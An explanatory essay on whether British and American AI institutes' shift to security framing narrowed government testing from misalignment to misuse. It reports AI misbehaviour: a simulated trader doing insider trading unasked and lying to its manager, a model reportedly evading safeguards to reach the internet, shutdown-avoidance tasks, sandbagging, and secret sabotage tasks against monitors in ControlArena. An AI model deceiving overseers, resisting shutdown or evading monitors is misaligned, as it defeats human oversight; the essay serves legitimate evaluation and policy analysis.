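# Whether security framing narrowed government AI evaluation from misalignment to misuse

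## What is the dispute about?

In 2025 the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of the public bodies that test advanced AI models. They began to describe the bodies' work as protection against crime and threats to national security, which is called *security framing*. Some critics think this change confined government testing to what hostile people might do with AI, such as attacking computer networks or making weapons, and dropped the question of what AI systems might do without being told to. Others think work on that question continued and only the vocabulary changed. The two countries have different records, so the answer for one may not hold for the other.

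### The two institutes

The British body is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests leading models before and after their release, and its website lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that no law obliges developers to hand over their models, so the institute depends on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test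 latest AI models, minister says*, which describes the arrangements with developers as voluntary agreements.

The American counterpart is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, and began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would stay inside the agency. Testing there is voluntary too. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a speech from that spring in which Lutnick said of AI models, "we're not going to regulate it". In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the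 term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that President Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The order covered the whole executive branch, so the third name is no evidence about what the centre tests.

The centre still formally answers to the Commerce Department, but in practice it has moved closer to the White House. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press article published by La Nación the following month, adds that the centre has no permanent director and a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's.

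### One break-in, several explanations

One example explains most of the terms in this argument. An AI model that can run commands on a computer breaks into a company's file server and copies the files it finds.

*Misuse* is harm that a person does with an AI system, as when a criminal uses one to carry out a cyber-attack or get help with a weapon. The model does what its user wants, and the user is the source of the problem.

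Perhaps a tester told the model to break into a dummy server on a sealed network. Nobody is harmed, and the tester learns that the model can do it.

*Misalignment* is when an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. For example, an employee might ask a model for a sales report, and the model might, without being told to, break into a server it has no permission to open because some of the figures are stored there. Misalignment does not require malice or a secret plan. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that something similar happened at OpenAI in 2026, when an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation.

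A server's logs might look the same whether a person told the AI to break in or the AI did so on its own. This is a large part of why the two sides can disagree about what the same test measured.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A misaligned model can still be under control, as when the employee notices the intrusion and ends the session, and the model stops. People have lost control if the model has meanwhile copied itself onto the file server and keeps running there. Loss of control does not have to begin with misalignment. The criminal might release a self-copying program of this sort and find that he cannot stop it. In an essay summarised by Business Standard, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI say that even a system built to follow instructions could become hard to control once people can no longer understand its decisions.

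*Autonomy risk* comes from a system's ability to carry out long tasks without human help, whoever or whatever sets its aim. A break-in may take dozens of steps over several hours, such as mapping the network, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, stealing a password and moving to the next machine. A model that needs an expert's help at each step is of little use to a criminal without expertise. It is also unlikely to reach the file server on its own when an employee has asked only for a sales report. Once a model can manage the whole sequence alone, the risks of misuse and misalignment both grow. A finding about autonomy therefore cannot be classed under either risk until someone specifies whose aim the model was serving.

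### What a test can show

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do when asked. For the break-in, testers build a network with known weaknesses, give the model its tools, explicitly tell it to break in, and count how often it succeeds over many runs. A *propensity evaluation* tests what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for the harmful act. Testers assign an innocent job such as the sales report, make it hard to finish by permitted means, leave the locked server within reach, and count how often the model tries to break into the server.

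The research areas on the British AI Security Institute's website include both sorts of question, though without these labels. Under "cyber misuse" the institute asks how much AI systems can assist with cyber-attacks. Under "autonomy" it asks how capable they are of copying themselves and evading control, which is also a question about ability, though it sounds like one about misalignment. Under "alignment" it asks how reliably AI systems behave as intended, which is a question about tendency.

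A capability test of autonomous hacking bears on both misuse and misalignment. It measures *c*, the share of runs in which the model gets into the server when told to. The other kind of test measures *p*, the share of ordinary jobs in which the model tries to get in unasked. If the model is as skilful unasked as when told to, it will break in unasked in about *p* × *c* of its ordinary jobs. If *c* is zero, so is the product, and neither the criminal's use of the model nor an unasked break-in during the sales report is a worry, provided that the testers got the model's best effort.

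If *c* is 0.9, the rate of uninstructed break-ins could be anything from 0 to 0.9. More capability testing won't narrow that range, because every run starts with a request and so provides no evidence about *p*. A government that ran only capability tests would know how much damage an uninstructed model could do, but not whether to expect any.

Propensity tests have problems too. If a model makes no attempt on the server in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. This follows from a common statistical rule of thumb, which puts the upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, at three divided by the number of runs. At that rate, a model that handles a million jobs a day would try 10,000 times a day. The model may also behave better when the set-up looks like a test. Testers can also miss bad behaviour if they check only the result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has co-written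 a paper on evaluating AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), gave the Associated Press the example of a flight booking, in the article that La Nación carried. Older methods checked only whether the model had booked the right flight, but a serious mistake along the way shows up only if someone examines every step. Similarly, a tester who checks only the finished sales report will mark the run as a success even if the model broke into the server.

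In practice, one exercise can test both capability and propensity. Testers might tell a model to break into one server, put the neighbouring server off limits and log everything. They will get a capability score and some evidence of propensity. So a team officially studying cyber-attacks may also find evidence about misalignment, if somebody reads the logs with that in mind.

### The two readings

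The *narrowing reading* is the claim that security framing confined government testing to misuse and adversaries' models. Meyer (2025) made an early version of this claim in Fortune on the day the British institute changed its name, writing in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok".

Meyer relied on an announcement, which may have left things out. A stronger version of the claim starts from how security organisations tend to work: they consider who is attacking, with what, and how to stop them. The criminal's break-in fits this approach, but the sales-report break-in has no attacker. An institute whose partners are an interior ministry and defence laboratories will hire people, choose projects and write reports with those partners in mind, and propensity testing could decline without anyone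 deciding to end it. The American centre's published task list lends this some support. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its examples, and mentions covert malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. An American model that breaks into a system to finish an assigned task fits that list badly, except as a demonstration of hacking skill.

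The *continuity reading* is the claim that work on misalignment and autonomy went on under security language. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, put it briefly when the name changed, saying that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security", as Meyer quotes him. That could mean that loss of control had always counted as a security matter, or that it had never been central. In the United States, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the centre's primary role "appears to be more or less the same". MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the core mission was continuing under a new name. These were first reactions and, like Meyer's, forecasts.

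The better argument for continuity is that a cyberattack is a security problem whether or not a human ordered it. The company attacked needs the same defences either way, and officials responsible for protecting a country from hacking would be foolish to ignore attacks that no human ordered. Security language might also protect work on misalignment, since a minister who is tired of hearing about "AI safety" may still fund national security. According to La Nación, some observers similarly think the American centre's move towards the White House could bring it prominence and perhaps money.

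The British government has since supplied evidence for the continuity reading. In November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed the Prime Minister on loss of control in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their conclusion, which they call highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The guardrails that Burnham then proposed in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) address both misalignment and misuse. They include that AI does what people want and they can step in when it does not, and that it stays out of the hands of bad actors. The letter shows that an institute with "security" in its name will still talk about loss of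 control. But it is not an evaluation, and it came 21 months after the renaming and after developers had disclosed a run of rogue behaviour by their own models, so it cannot show that the work never lapsed in between.

The dispute is about whether anyone in government still runs the sales-report test, and whether they would if the framing were different. Nobody disputes that both governments test for misuse.

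This dispute is often confused with a separate complaint, that security framing draws attention away from bias and other social harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected in 2025 that the renaming of the British institute left no one responsible for harms from bias and discrimination. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice said in 2026 that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The point about bias is largely undisputed, because the government told the UK Parliament that the institute's work does not centre on it. But this is not evidence that work on misalignment was lost, because a government can drop its work on bias and keep all of its work on misalignment.

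### Task, work and publication

People who say that government testing "narrowed" may mean the stated task, the work done or the work published. Any one of these can narrow while the others stay the same.

The *stated task* is the purpose that ministers and official web pages give for an institute. Anyone can check it, but it is easy to read too much into it. Officials write these statements for a political audience and list a few vivid examples after "such as". Staff can continue a wide range of work under a phrase like "serious risks with security implications".

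The *work done* is what the testers actually run, and outsiders see little of it. It can shrink while the task stays the same, because money runs short or companies withhold their models. For example, British testers reportedly had to wait 17 days for new American models, although their task had not changed.

Outsiders rely mostly on the *work published*, which can mislead them, as the American centre shows. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking since August why its reports on how safely certain systems performed no longer came out. But CNA noted that the centre still has a role in the administration's arrangements for testing models before release, so it may well be running tests without publishing the results. It has not stopped publishing entirely either, since NIST lists guidance on handling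 incidents during AI training and evaluation that the centre issued under its newest name.

Security framing could reduce what institutes publish without changing what they test. Toh told the Associated Press that the administration presents model safety as something that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. If officials act on that view, they may withhold results that they would once have released. Outsiders cannot distinguish a withheld propensity test from one that nobody ran, so an institute's general silence is weak evidence that it has stopped testing for misalignment. The evidence is stronger if the institute keeps publishing tests of models hacking on request but never publishes tests of models hacking unasked, because secrecy alone would not explain that difference well.

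## What did the two institutes test before they were renamed?

In 2024, when both institutes still had "safety" in their names, their main published evaluations already measured how well models could hack on request, but not how often they would do so unasked. Any claim that testing later narrowed has to compare it with those evaluations, not with the more ambitious founding plans.

### The British plan

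The plan is in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented to Parliament in the month of the institute's launch. Early tests would cover four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that help malicious people, for example in cybercrime, chemistry, biology or mass disinformation
- societal impacts, such as bias, loss of privacy, manipulation and damage to democracy
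- system safety and security, meaning how well a developer's safeguards withstand attack
- loss of control

Under loss of control, the department listed deceiving human operators, self-replicating and adapting to people's attempts to intervene. It added that testers might track how far AI systems could help create more powerful ones. One passage refers to "abilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control", so propensity testing was within the institute's scope from the start. However, the fuller list of testing priorities mentions only abilities, and the department may have used "tendencies" loosely.

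The paper put both safety and security in scope from the start, and argued that only governments could run tests touching on national security, because those tests need very sensitive knowledge. This partly supports Hogarth's remark in 2025 that the focus had always been on security. But the UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, which it called the most unlikely but extreme risk.

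Three months later the institute had about two dozen researchers, and UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) described its working method (AISI is short for AI Safety Institute). The institute now defined evaluation as assessing a system's capabilities. This definition no longer included tendencies, a year before the institute removed "safety" from its name. It also replaced the heading "loss of control" with "autonomous systems", which covered a model's ability to copy itself online, to persuade or deceive people, and to create models more capable than itself. In October 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* still listed as a priority whether models could act on their own "in ways that might limit human oversight".

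### Two early tests of tendency

The February 2024 paper nevertheless describes two experiments that measured what models do unasked.

Apollo Research, a partner of the institute, built one of these tests for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Its researchers had a language model act as a stock trader for a fictional company and told it that insider trading is illegal. One simulated colleague then warned it that the company might go bankrupt, and another passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model bought the stock 70 per cent of the time. When its manager asked whether it had inside information, it frequently lied, after reasoning in a private notepad that it should not admit to insider trading.

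This is close to the sales-report test, because nobody told the model to break the law. It was a single, high-pressure scenario. UK AISI called it a demonstration and drew no conclusion about how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

The institute's own staff ran the other experiment, which tested for bias. They invented profiles of teenagers, varying the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, and asked a model to recommend careers as a friend might. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time if the parents were affluent and 13 per cent of the time if they were less affluent. Nobody had asked for biased advice, so this was a propensity evaluation. The institute could evidently run one within months of its launch. It applied the method to a social harm, the part of its work that the government later moved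 away from.

Its other summit material on autonomous systems did not measure how likely models were to misbehave on their own. METR, an AI safety research lab, tested capability by telling a model to steal a student volunteer's login details. The model planned the attack, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but could not finish setting up an email account to send it from. Redwood Research, another partner, had a weaker model check code in which a stronger one had planted security flaws, and the checker missed them about half the time. The result is relevant to loss of control because it concerns whether people could catch a misbehaving model, but it does not show how often a model would plant flaws on its own.

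### The first British results

UK AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It had run the tests that April, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The tests covered four areas and five language models that were already on the market, which the institute identified only by colour.

In cybersecurity, the best models solved more than half of the hacking puzzles written for high-school students but made little progress on those for university students. In chemistry and biology, most models answered over 600 expert-written questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Simple attacks got past the safeguards of every model tested at least once in five attempts on almost every harmful question.

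The remaining area was agents. UK AISI wrote that handing digital work to AI agents brings risks "both from misuse and from inadvertent misalignment". Misalignment was therefore one reason for the tests, but they measured only how many software jobs the models could finish. Two models completed 20 to 40 per cent of the jobs that would take an expert less than an hour. None completed any of the long jobs, which can take an expert over four hours.

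In all four areas, the testers scored whether a model complied with a harmful request, whether its answer was correct, and whether it completed its task. Compliance scores measure a kind of tendency, namely how readily a model helps, but they are about misuse because a person has already asked for the harm.

This order of work was partly defensible in the spring of 2024, when models still failed at long tasks they were told to do and measuring their tendencies could arguably wait. That defence weakens as models improve, and it was incomplete even then, because Apollo's trader needed very few steps to break the law.

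### The American mandate

The American institute's remit grew out of President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which introduced a category called the "dual-use foundation model". Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) quotes the main conditions. The model must be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

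The order then gives three examples of such tasks, which CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank on national security, reproduces:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyber-attacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

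The last of these three examples in the order's definition comes closest to loss of control. It doesn't specify who is doing the evading, so it could cover a model that deceives its operators or a person who uses a model to hide from the authorities. It also describes a capability, since it concerns performance at a task. Still, it shows that the US government already counted escape from human control among security risks in 2023, and CNAS read all three examples as national security risks. Evidently, loss of control could be discussed in the language of security.

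Biden's successor rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the definition lapsed with it. This was more than four months before the American institute changed its name, so the renaming did not cause whatever the institute lost with the definition.

In October 2024, Biden gave the institute more specific instructions in a National Security Memorandum, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He directed it to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The tests were to assess whether a model could aid offensive cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, autonomously carry out malicious behaviour, or automate the building of other models with these abilities.

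A national security memorandum had therefore put autonomy in the American institute's mandate before the renaming. But a model that autonomously carries out "malicious behaviour" is not necessarily misaligned, because a criminal could have given it the goal. The memorandum, like the executive order, focused on what models can do.

### The joint tests of late 2024

In November and December 2024, the two institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both models are long out of date, so their scores matter here only because they show what the testers chose to measure.

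Each institute ran its own tests during a short period of access before release. For the tests of practical skill, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) connected Sonnet to a program that sent it a task description, a list of its tools and a record of its steps so far. Sonnet proposed a command, the program ran it on an isolated virtual machine and returned the output, and this repeated until Sonnet finished or ran out of steps. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1 in much the same way.

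| Area and tester | Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, US | 40 public hacking puzzles | 32.5% solved | 45% solved |
| Cyber, UK | Challenges at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" | 36% solved | 36% solved |
| Biology, US | Multiple-choice research questions | Mostly well below human experts; better with software tools | Similar to comparison models; better with software tools |
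| AI development, US | Improving machine-learning programs (0% = no improvement, 100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering, UK | Practical programming and repair jobs | 66% success | 50% success |
| General reasoning, UK | Research and problem-solving jobs | 47% success | 57% success |
| Safeguards, both | Attempts to get round the model's refusals | Attacks usually worked | Not included |

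Small gaps in these figures mean little. Sonnet scored 36 per cent on the British apprentice-level challenges in the November report and 46 per cent in the December one. The o1 exercise included only 13 such challenges, so a difference of ten percentage points is about one challenge. The early version of o1 also had trouble using its tools, which probably lowered its scores.

The table has no British biology results because the British institute chose not to publish them. It had announced in February 2024 that it would release only some of its findings and restrict those that were sensitive for national security, so the new name did not cause the results to be withheld. Security agencies were also already involved before the renaming. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists specialists from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure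 Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security among those who helped the American testers.

The closest thing to a loss-of-control test is a British task called "Avoid Shutdown", which appears in the o1 report under software engineering. The model had to make sure that a program would write a certain value to a file after the model had been shut down, while an adversary tried to stop this, for instance by ending any process the model had started. Across 28 variants of the task, o1 succeeded in 11 per cent of its attempts and Sonnet in 21 per cent. With ten attempts at each variant, o1 succeeded at least once on 57 per cent of them and Sonnet on 71 per cent.

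The models were following instructions, although the task's name suggests that they were resisting shutdown. Their scores therefore don't measure how often either model would try to resist shutdown unasked. The result is still relevant to loss of control, because a model that could never survive its own shutdown would be easier to contain.

Tests of AI development are harder to classify. The British plan of 2023 listed the ability to create more powerful AI under loss of control. The joint reports give a broader reason for testing it, which is to understand AI progress and risks in general. In their only concrete example, which is about misuse, a model that can't help with a cyber-attack might still help someone build one that can. The same score can be used to assess either loss of control or misuse, so a later report could stop mentioning loss of control and still include the test.

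The testers might have found evidence of misalignment in the logs if they had looked for it. In the o1 exercise, American cyber specialists read transcripts, but US AISI and UK AISI describe their comments as covering the difficulty and realism of the puzzles and the models' strengths and limitations. On the software and reasoning tasks, the British testers relied on automatic scoring and did not inspect every run. A model that did something forbidden on the way to a correct answer could have passed, as in Kapoor's flight-booking example. Neither joint report states how often the models took harmful actions that nobody requested. The o1 report describes the exercise as limited to measuring capabilities in a specific set of domains, and the Sonnet report adds only safeguards to that scope.

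### A guideline about misuse

The American institute also wrote a guideline for developers, NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, with a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. It covers only deliberate misuse and explicitly excludes accidental harms.

The sales-report break-in falls outside such a guideline, because the employee did not misuse anything. A developer could follow all of the advice and never check whether its model breaks into servers unasked. Although the guideline took the term "dual-use foundation model" from Biden's executive order, whose definition included the evasion of human control, it dealt only with harm that people intend. The American institute set this limit while it was still called a safety institute, and kept it in the second draft, after the October memorandum had called for tests of autonomous behaviour.

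A guideline on misuse does not imply that its writers thought accidents unimportant, because agencies often issue guidance one subject at a time. The institute was also testing models' skill at AI development in the same months. But part of the American focus on misuse clearly predates the new name, so the renaming cannot have caused it.

In the United States, a shortage of propensity tests after June 2025 would not show that evaluation had narrowed, because the institute had published none before then. A loss of autonomy testing would, because the memorandum required it and the joint evaluations included some of it. In Britain, if the institute published only capability tests after February 2025, it would match its 2024 model evaluations but fall short of its founding plan. If it regularly published tests of what models do unasked, its work on misalignment would have grown after the renaming.

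## What did the renamings change in the institutes' stated tasks?

The British institute's stated tasks no longer included studying bias but still included loss of control, and three months after the renaming it published detailed plans to test for misalignment. The American institute's new task list left out the autonomous behaviour that President Biden had told the institute to test, and mentioned hidden misbehaviour only in connection with adversaries' models.

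### What Peter Kyle announced

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, explained the new name in a speech and a press release on 14 February 2025, and in a letter and a written statement to Parliament on 24 February.

The UK Government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, and child sexual abuse as dangers, all of which involve a person using AI to do harm. It does not mention loss of control. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre.

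Loss of control does appear in the speech Kyle gave the same day. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". Meyer's judgement in Fortune that the institute no longer seemed concerned with AI running amok fits the press release but not the speech.

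Ten days later, Kyle (2025) was vaguer in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He repeated the four dangers, and only at the end cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might also come "from the models themselves". He wrote that the country must not ignore these risks, but did not say who was responsible for addressing them. The written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), repeats this passage and adds a sentence in which Kyle called the institute "critical to this mission".

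Loss of control therefore remained part of the institute's stated task, but without the new team and partner ministry that Kyle gave to the work on crime.

Kyle also promised in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". That cannot be literally true, because the same release announced a new team and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the written statement he went further, describing the institute's priorities as those it had "always focussed on". But the government's 2023 plan had listed bias among the subjects for early tests, and the institute's staff had tested a model's careers advice for bias. Kyle told Onwurah that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. As he described them, none of these programmes involved testing the leading models.

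In Munich, Kyle told the institute to test models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly. He said that the government could share these results with allies but could not discuss them in public. A count of the institute's published tests after February 2025 may therefore omit some that it never meant to publish.

### The British research agenda

In May 2025 the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, which set out its priorities in far more detail than Kyle had. The agenda covers six areas of risk. Three are cyber misuse, criminal misuse, and "dual-use science", which includes help with weapons. The others are autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Separate teams work on remedies, including control and alignment.

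The definition of autonomous-systems risk has two parts. The first is "the misuse of AI systems escalating out of control", as when a criminal releases a self-copying program and cannot stop it. The second is "systems taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight", which doesn't require a criminal. The sales-report break-in would fall under the second part if nobody was watching the session.

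In May 2025 the tests the institute described in this area still measured ability. Its staff took an outcome they feared, such as a model copying itself across the internet, and broke it down into the skills it would require. They built mock websites and networks to test each skill. This produced 50 tasks on self-replication. In one of them, a model had to complete a legitimate job while copying out another model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without a second AI system noticing.

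In its plans, under the heading "Building propensity evaluations", the institute wrote that it expected to research how far models are misaligned. It would study self-preservation, the undermining of controls, attempts to cause catastrophic harm, and "instrumental behaviour", meaning steps such as gaining access or resources that help with almost any goal. It said it would need new methods to catch behaviour that is rare but possible.

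The institute also planned to study *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately hides what it can do or would do. It described three ways this could happen:

- The model misbehaves so rarely that a small test misses it.
- The model behaves well until it sees evidence that the date is later than any pre-release test would be.
- The model recognises a test and underperforms on purpose.

Each of these would also spoil an ordinary capability test, so even a team that cared only about misuse would have reason to study them.

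The control team assumes that a model may be misaligned and studies whether monitoring and restrictions would stop it from doing damage. In its test environment, ControlArena, an AI agent receives a normal job and a secret second one. The institute planned to focus on four secret jobs: stealing model weights, stealing passwords and similar secrets, running unauthorised copies inside a developer's systems, and sabotaging safety research. The agent is told to misbehave, so these tests measure how well the defences work, not how likely the model is to misbehave on its own.

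The alignment team works on training models not to attempt harm. It began with honesty, because a deceptive model could conceal its other faults. One method it studies is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a less capable judge decides. A known weakness is that a dishonest debater can easily build an argument so complex that an honest one would need far too long to expose the flaw. The team looks for mathematical proofs that a training method will produce an honest model if training runs to completion, and for experiments to check whether it does so in practice.

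Britain's institute left propensity out of its definition of evaluation in 2024, but put it back in its plans three months after dropping "safety" from its name. This is the strongest textual evidence that the British renaming did not narrow evaluation from misalignment to misuse.

The agenda also restored some of what Kyle's list had left out. The societal resilience area, new in 2025, covers job losses, overreliance on AI and unreliable outputs that could damage health. The human influence area covers manipulation and emotional dependence on chatbots. The institute also planned more work on careers advice, but it would now study whether such advice helps or harms people's wellbeing instead of whether it is biased.

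The agenda is still only a statement of intentions. The institute wrote it partly to attract staff and collaborators, presumably including alignment researchers, and gave no budget or headcount for any area. It also withheld the details of its work on dual-use science, so the agenda probably understates how much the institute worked on misuse.

The AI Security Institute's brief mission statement on the government's website, which now places the institute in the Cabinet Office, is consistent with either reading. It refers only to understanding "the risks posed by advanced AI" and developing remedies.

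### Lutnick's list

The American renaming came with a formal list of tasks. Howard Lutnick announced it in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, where he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The tasks he then gave the centre nevertheless consist largely of national security work. The centre is to:

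- serve as the AI industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research
- help to write voluntary standards and guidelines on the security of AI systems
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security
- compare American and adversary systems, and track the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition
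- assess the security flaws and foreign influence that could come with using adversaries' systems, including backdoors
- coordinate evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies
- resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and seek American dominance of international standards

The House Science Committee (2026) later said Lutnick had restructured the institute's responsibilities as well as renaming it, whereas FedScoop's first impression was that the role was more or less the same.

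The comparison with Biden's memorandum of October 2024 supports the committee. Biden had told the institute to test for autonomous malicious behaviour and the automated building of dangerous models, but Lutnick's list mentions neither. Staff could have continued such tests under the broad task of comparing the "capabilities" of American and adversary systems, but the list does not require them to.

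A *backdoor* is a hidden flaw that someone plants in a system. For example, a developer might train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. This isn't misalignment, because the developer intended the harm. But a tester could look for backdoors and misalignment in much the same way, by giving the model ordinary jobs and watching for harmful acts that nobody requested. Lutnick's list therefore gives the centre a reason to run something like the sales-report test on a Chinese model, but for an American model it includes only the general instruction to evaluate dangerous capabilities.

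The centre's duty to resist foreign regulation could affect what it publishes, even though it isn't a testing task. Evidence that American models misbehave without being instructed to would help the regulators the centre is supposed to oppose. The centre may therefore have a motive to withhold such evidence, though that doesn't show that it has done so.

### What makes a risk demonstrable?

Lutnick did not define the "demonstrable risks" the centre is to focus on, and whether misalignment falls within its remit depends largely on what that phrase means.

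A demonstrable risk is presumably any risk that a test can reveal, even if it has not yet caused harm. Kyle's list includes biological weapons, and the evidence he cited for that danger in Munich was that models had reached PhD-level scores on tests made up of chemistry and biology questions. Demonstrable risks would then also include a model that can copy itself to another server when told to, and even the uninstructed insider trading in Apollo Research's experiment.

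Even so, the phrase favours capability tests. A tester who wants to show that a model can break into a server can tell it to keep trying until it succeeds. This method can't show whether the model tends to break in without being told to. If a model breaks into the locked server once in every 1,000 sales reports, a tester who runs 300 reports has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no break-in, which would leave a real risk undemonstrated.

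An agency ordered to concentrate on demonstrable risks has little reason to look for tendencies that nobody has demonstrated yet, but a tendency cannot be demonstrated until someone looks for it. This would matter most for misalignment that has not yet appeared in any test or accident.

However, the phrase is a weaker obstacle than it might seem. Lutnick wrote "such as" before his examples, so the list is not exhaustive. After developers disclosed rogue behaviour by their own models in 2026, uninstructed break-ins were demonstrable under any definition. If the centre still ignored them, the wording of its task list would hardly justify that.

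### The AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, came closer to addressing misalignment than Lutnick had (White House, 2025). One section begins by acknowledging that the inner workings of advanced AI systems are "poorly understood". It adds that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict and limits its use in defence.

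The White House therefore recommended a research programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within limits) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, would lead the programme with the centre as a partner. The White House also proposed a hackathon at which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, security flaws and "use control".

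The law firm Steptoe headed its commentary on these passages "AI Safety By Another Name?". Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the plan never uses the phrase "AI safety", although experts in that field would recognise many of the plan's concepts. The legal research group LawAI welcomed the recommendations on interpretability and control. The plan's introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces with comments, also commits the government to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". This is hard to reconcile with a focus on demonstrable risks, because nobody can demonstrate a risk they have not foreseen. But the introduction does not assign the monitoring to any particular agency.

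The centre's leading roles in the plan are narrower. It would evaluate advanced models for national security risks, chiefly cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would also examine adversaries' systems for backdoors "and other malicious behavior". The White House wanted American models tested because their dangers were probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". On this reasoning, an American model's capabilities matter most, because an adversary's model will soon have them too. The reasoning does not address how an American model behaves when nobody has asked for harm.

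The plan does contain one clear request for a propensity evaluation, on a different subject. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as archived in AGORA, Georgetown University's collection of AI policy, directs the centre to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. A tester would naturally do this by asking ordinary political questions and counting the slanted or missing answers. Michael Depp, a researcher at CNAS, called the proposal a great first step. The administration evidently did not object in principle to testing what models do unprompted, and it chose to test for foreign propaganda.

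Commenting on a neighbouring recommendation about ideological bias, Depp's colleague Caleb Withers noted that a language model's behaviour often emerges in training without any deliberate choice by its developer. This applies to misalignment as well. Unlike the backdoors an inspector looks for, misaligned behaviour is not designed by anyone, and American models can have it as easily as Chinese ones.

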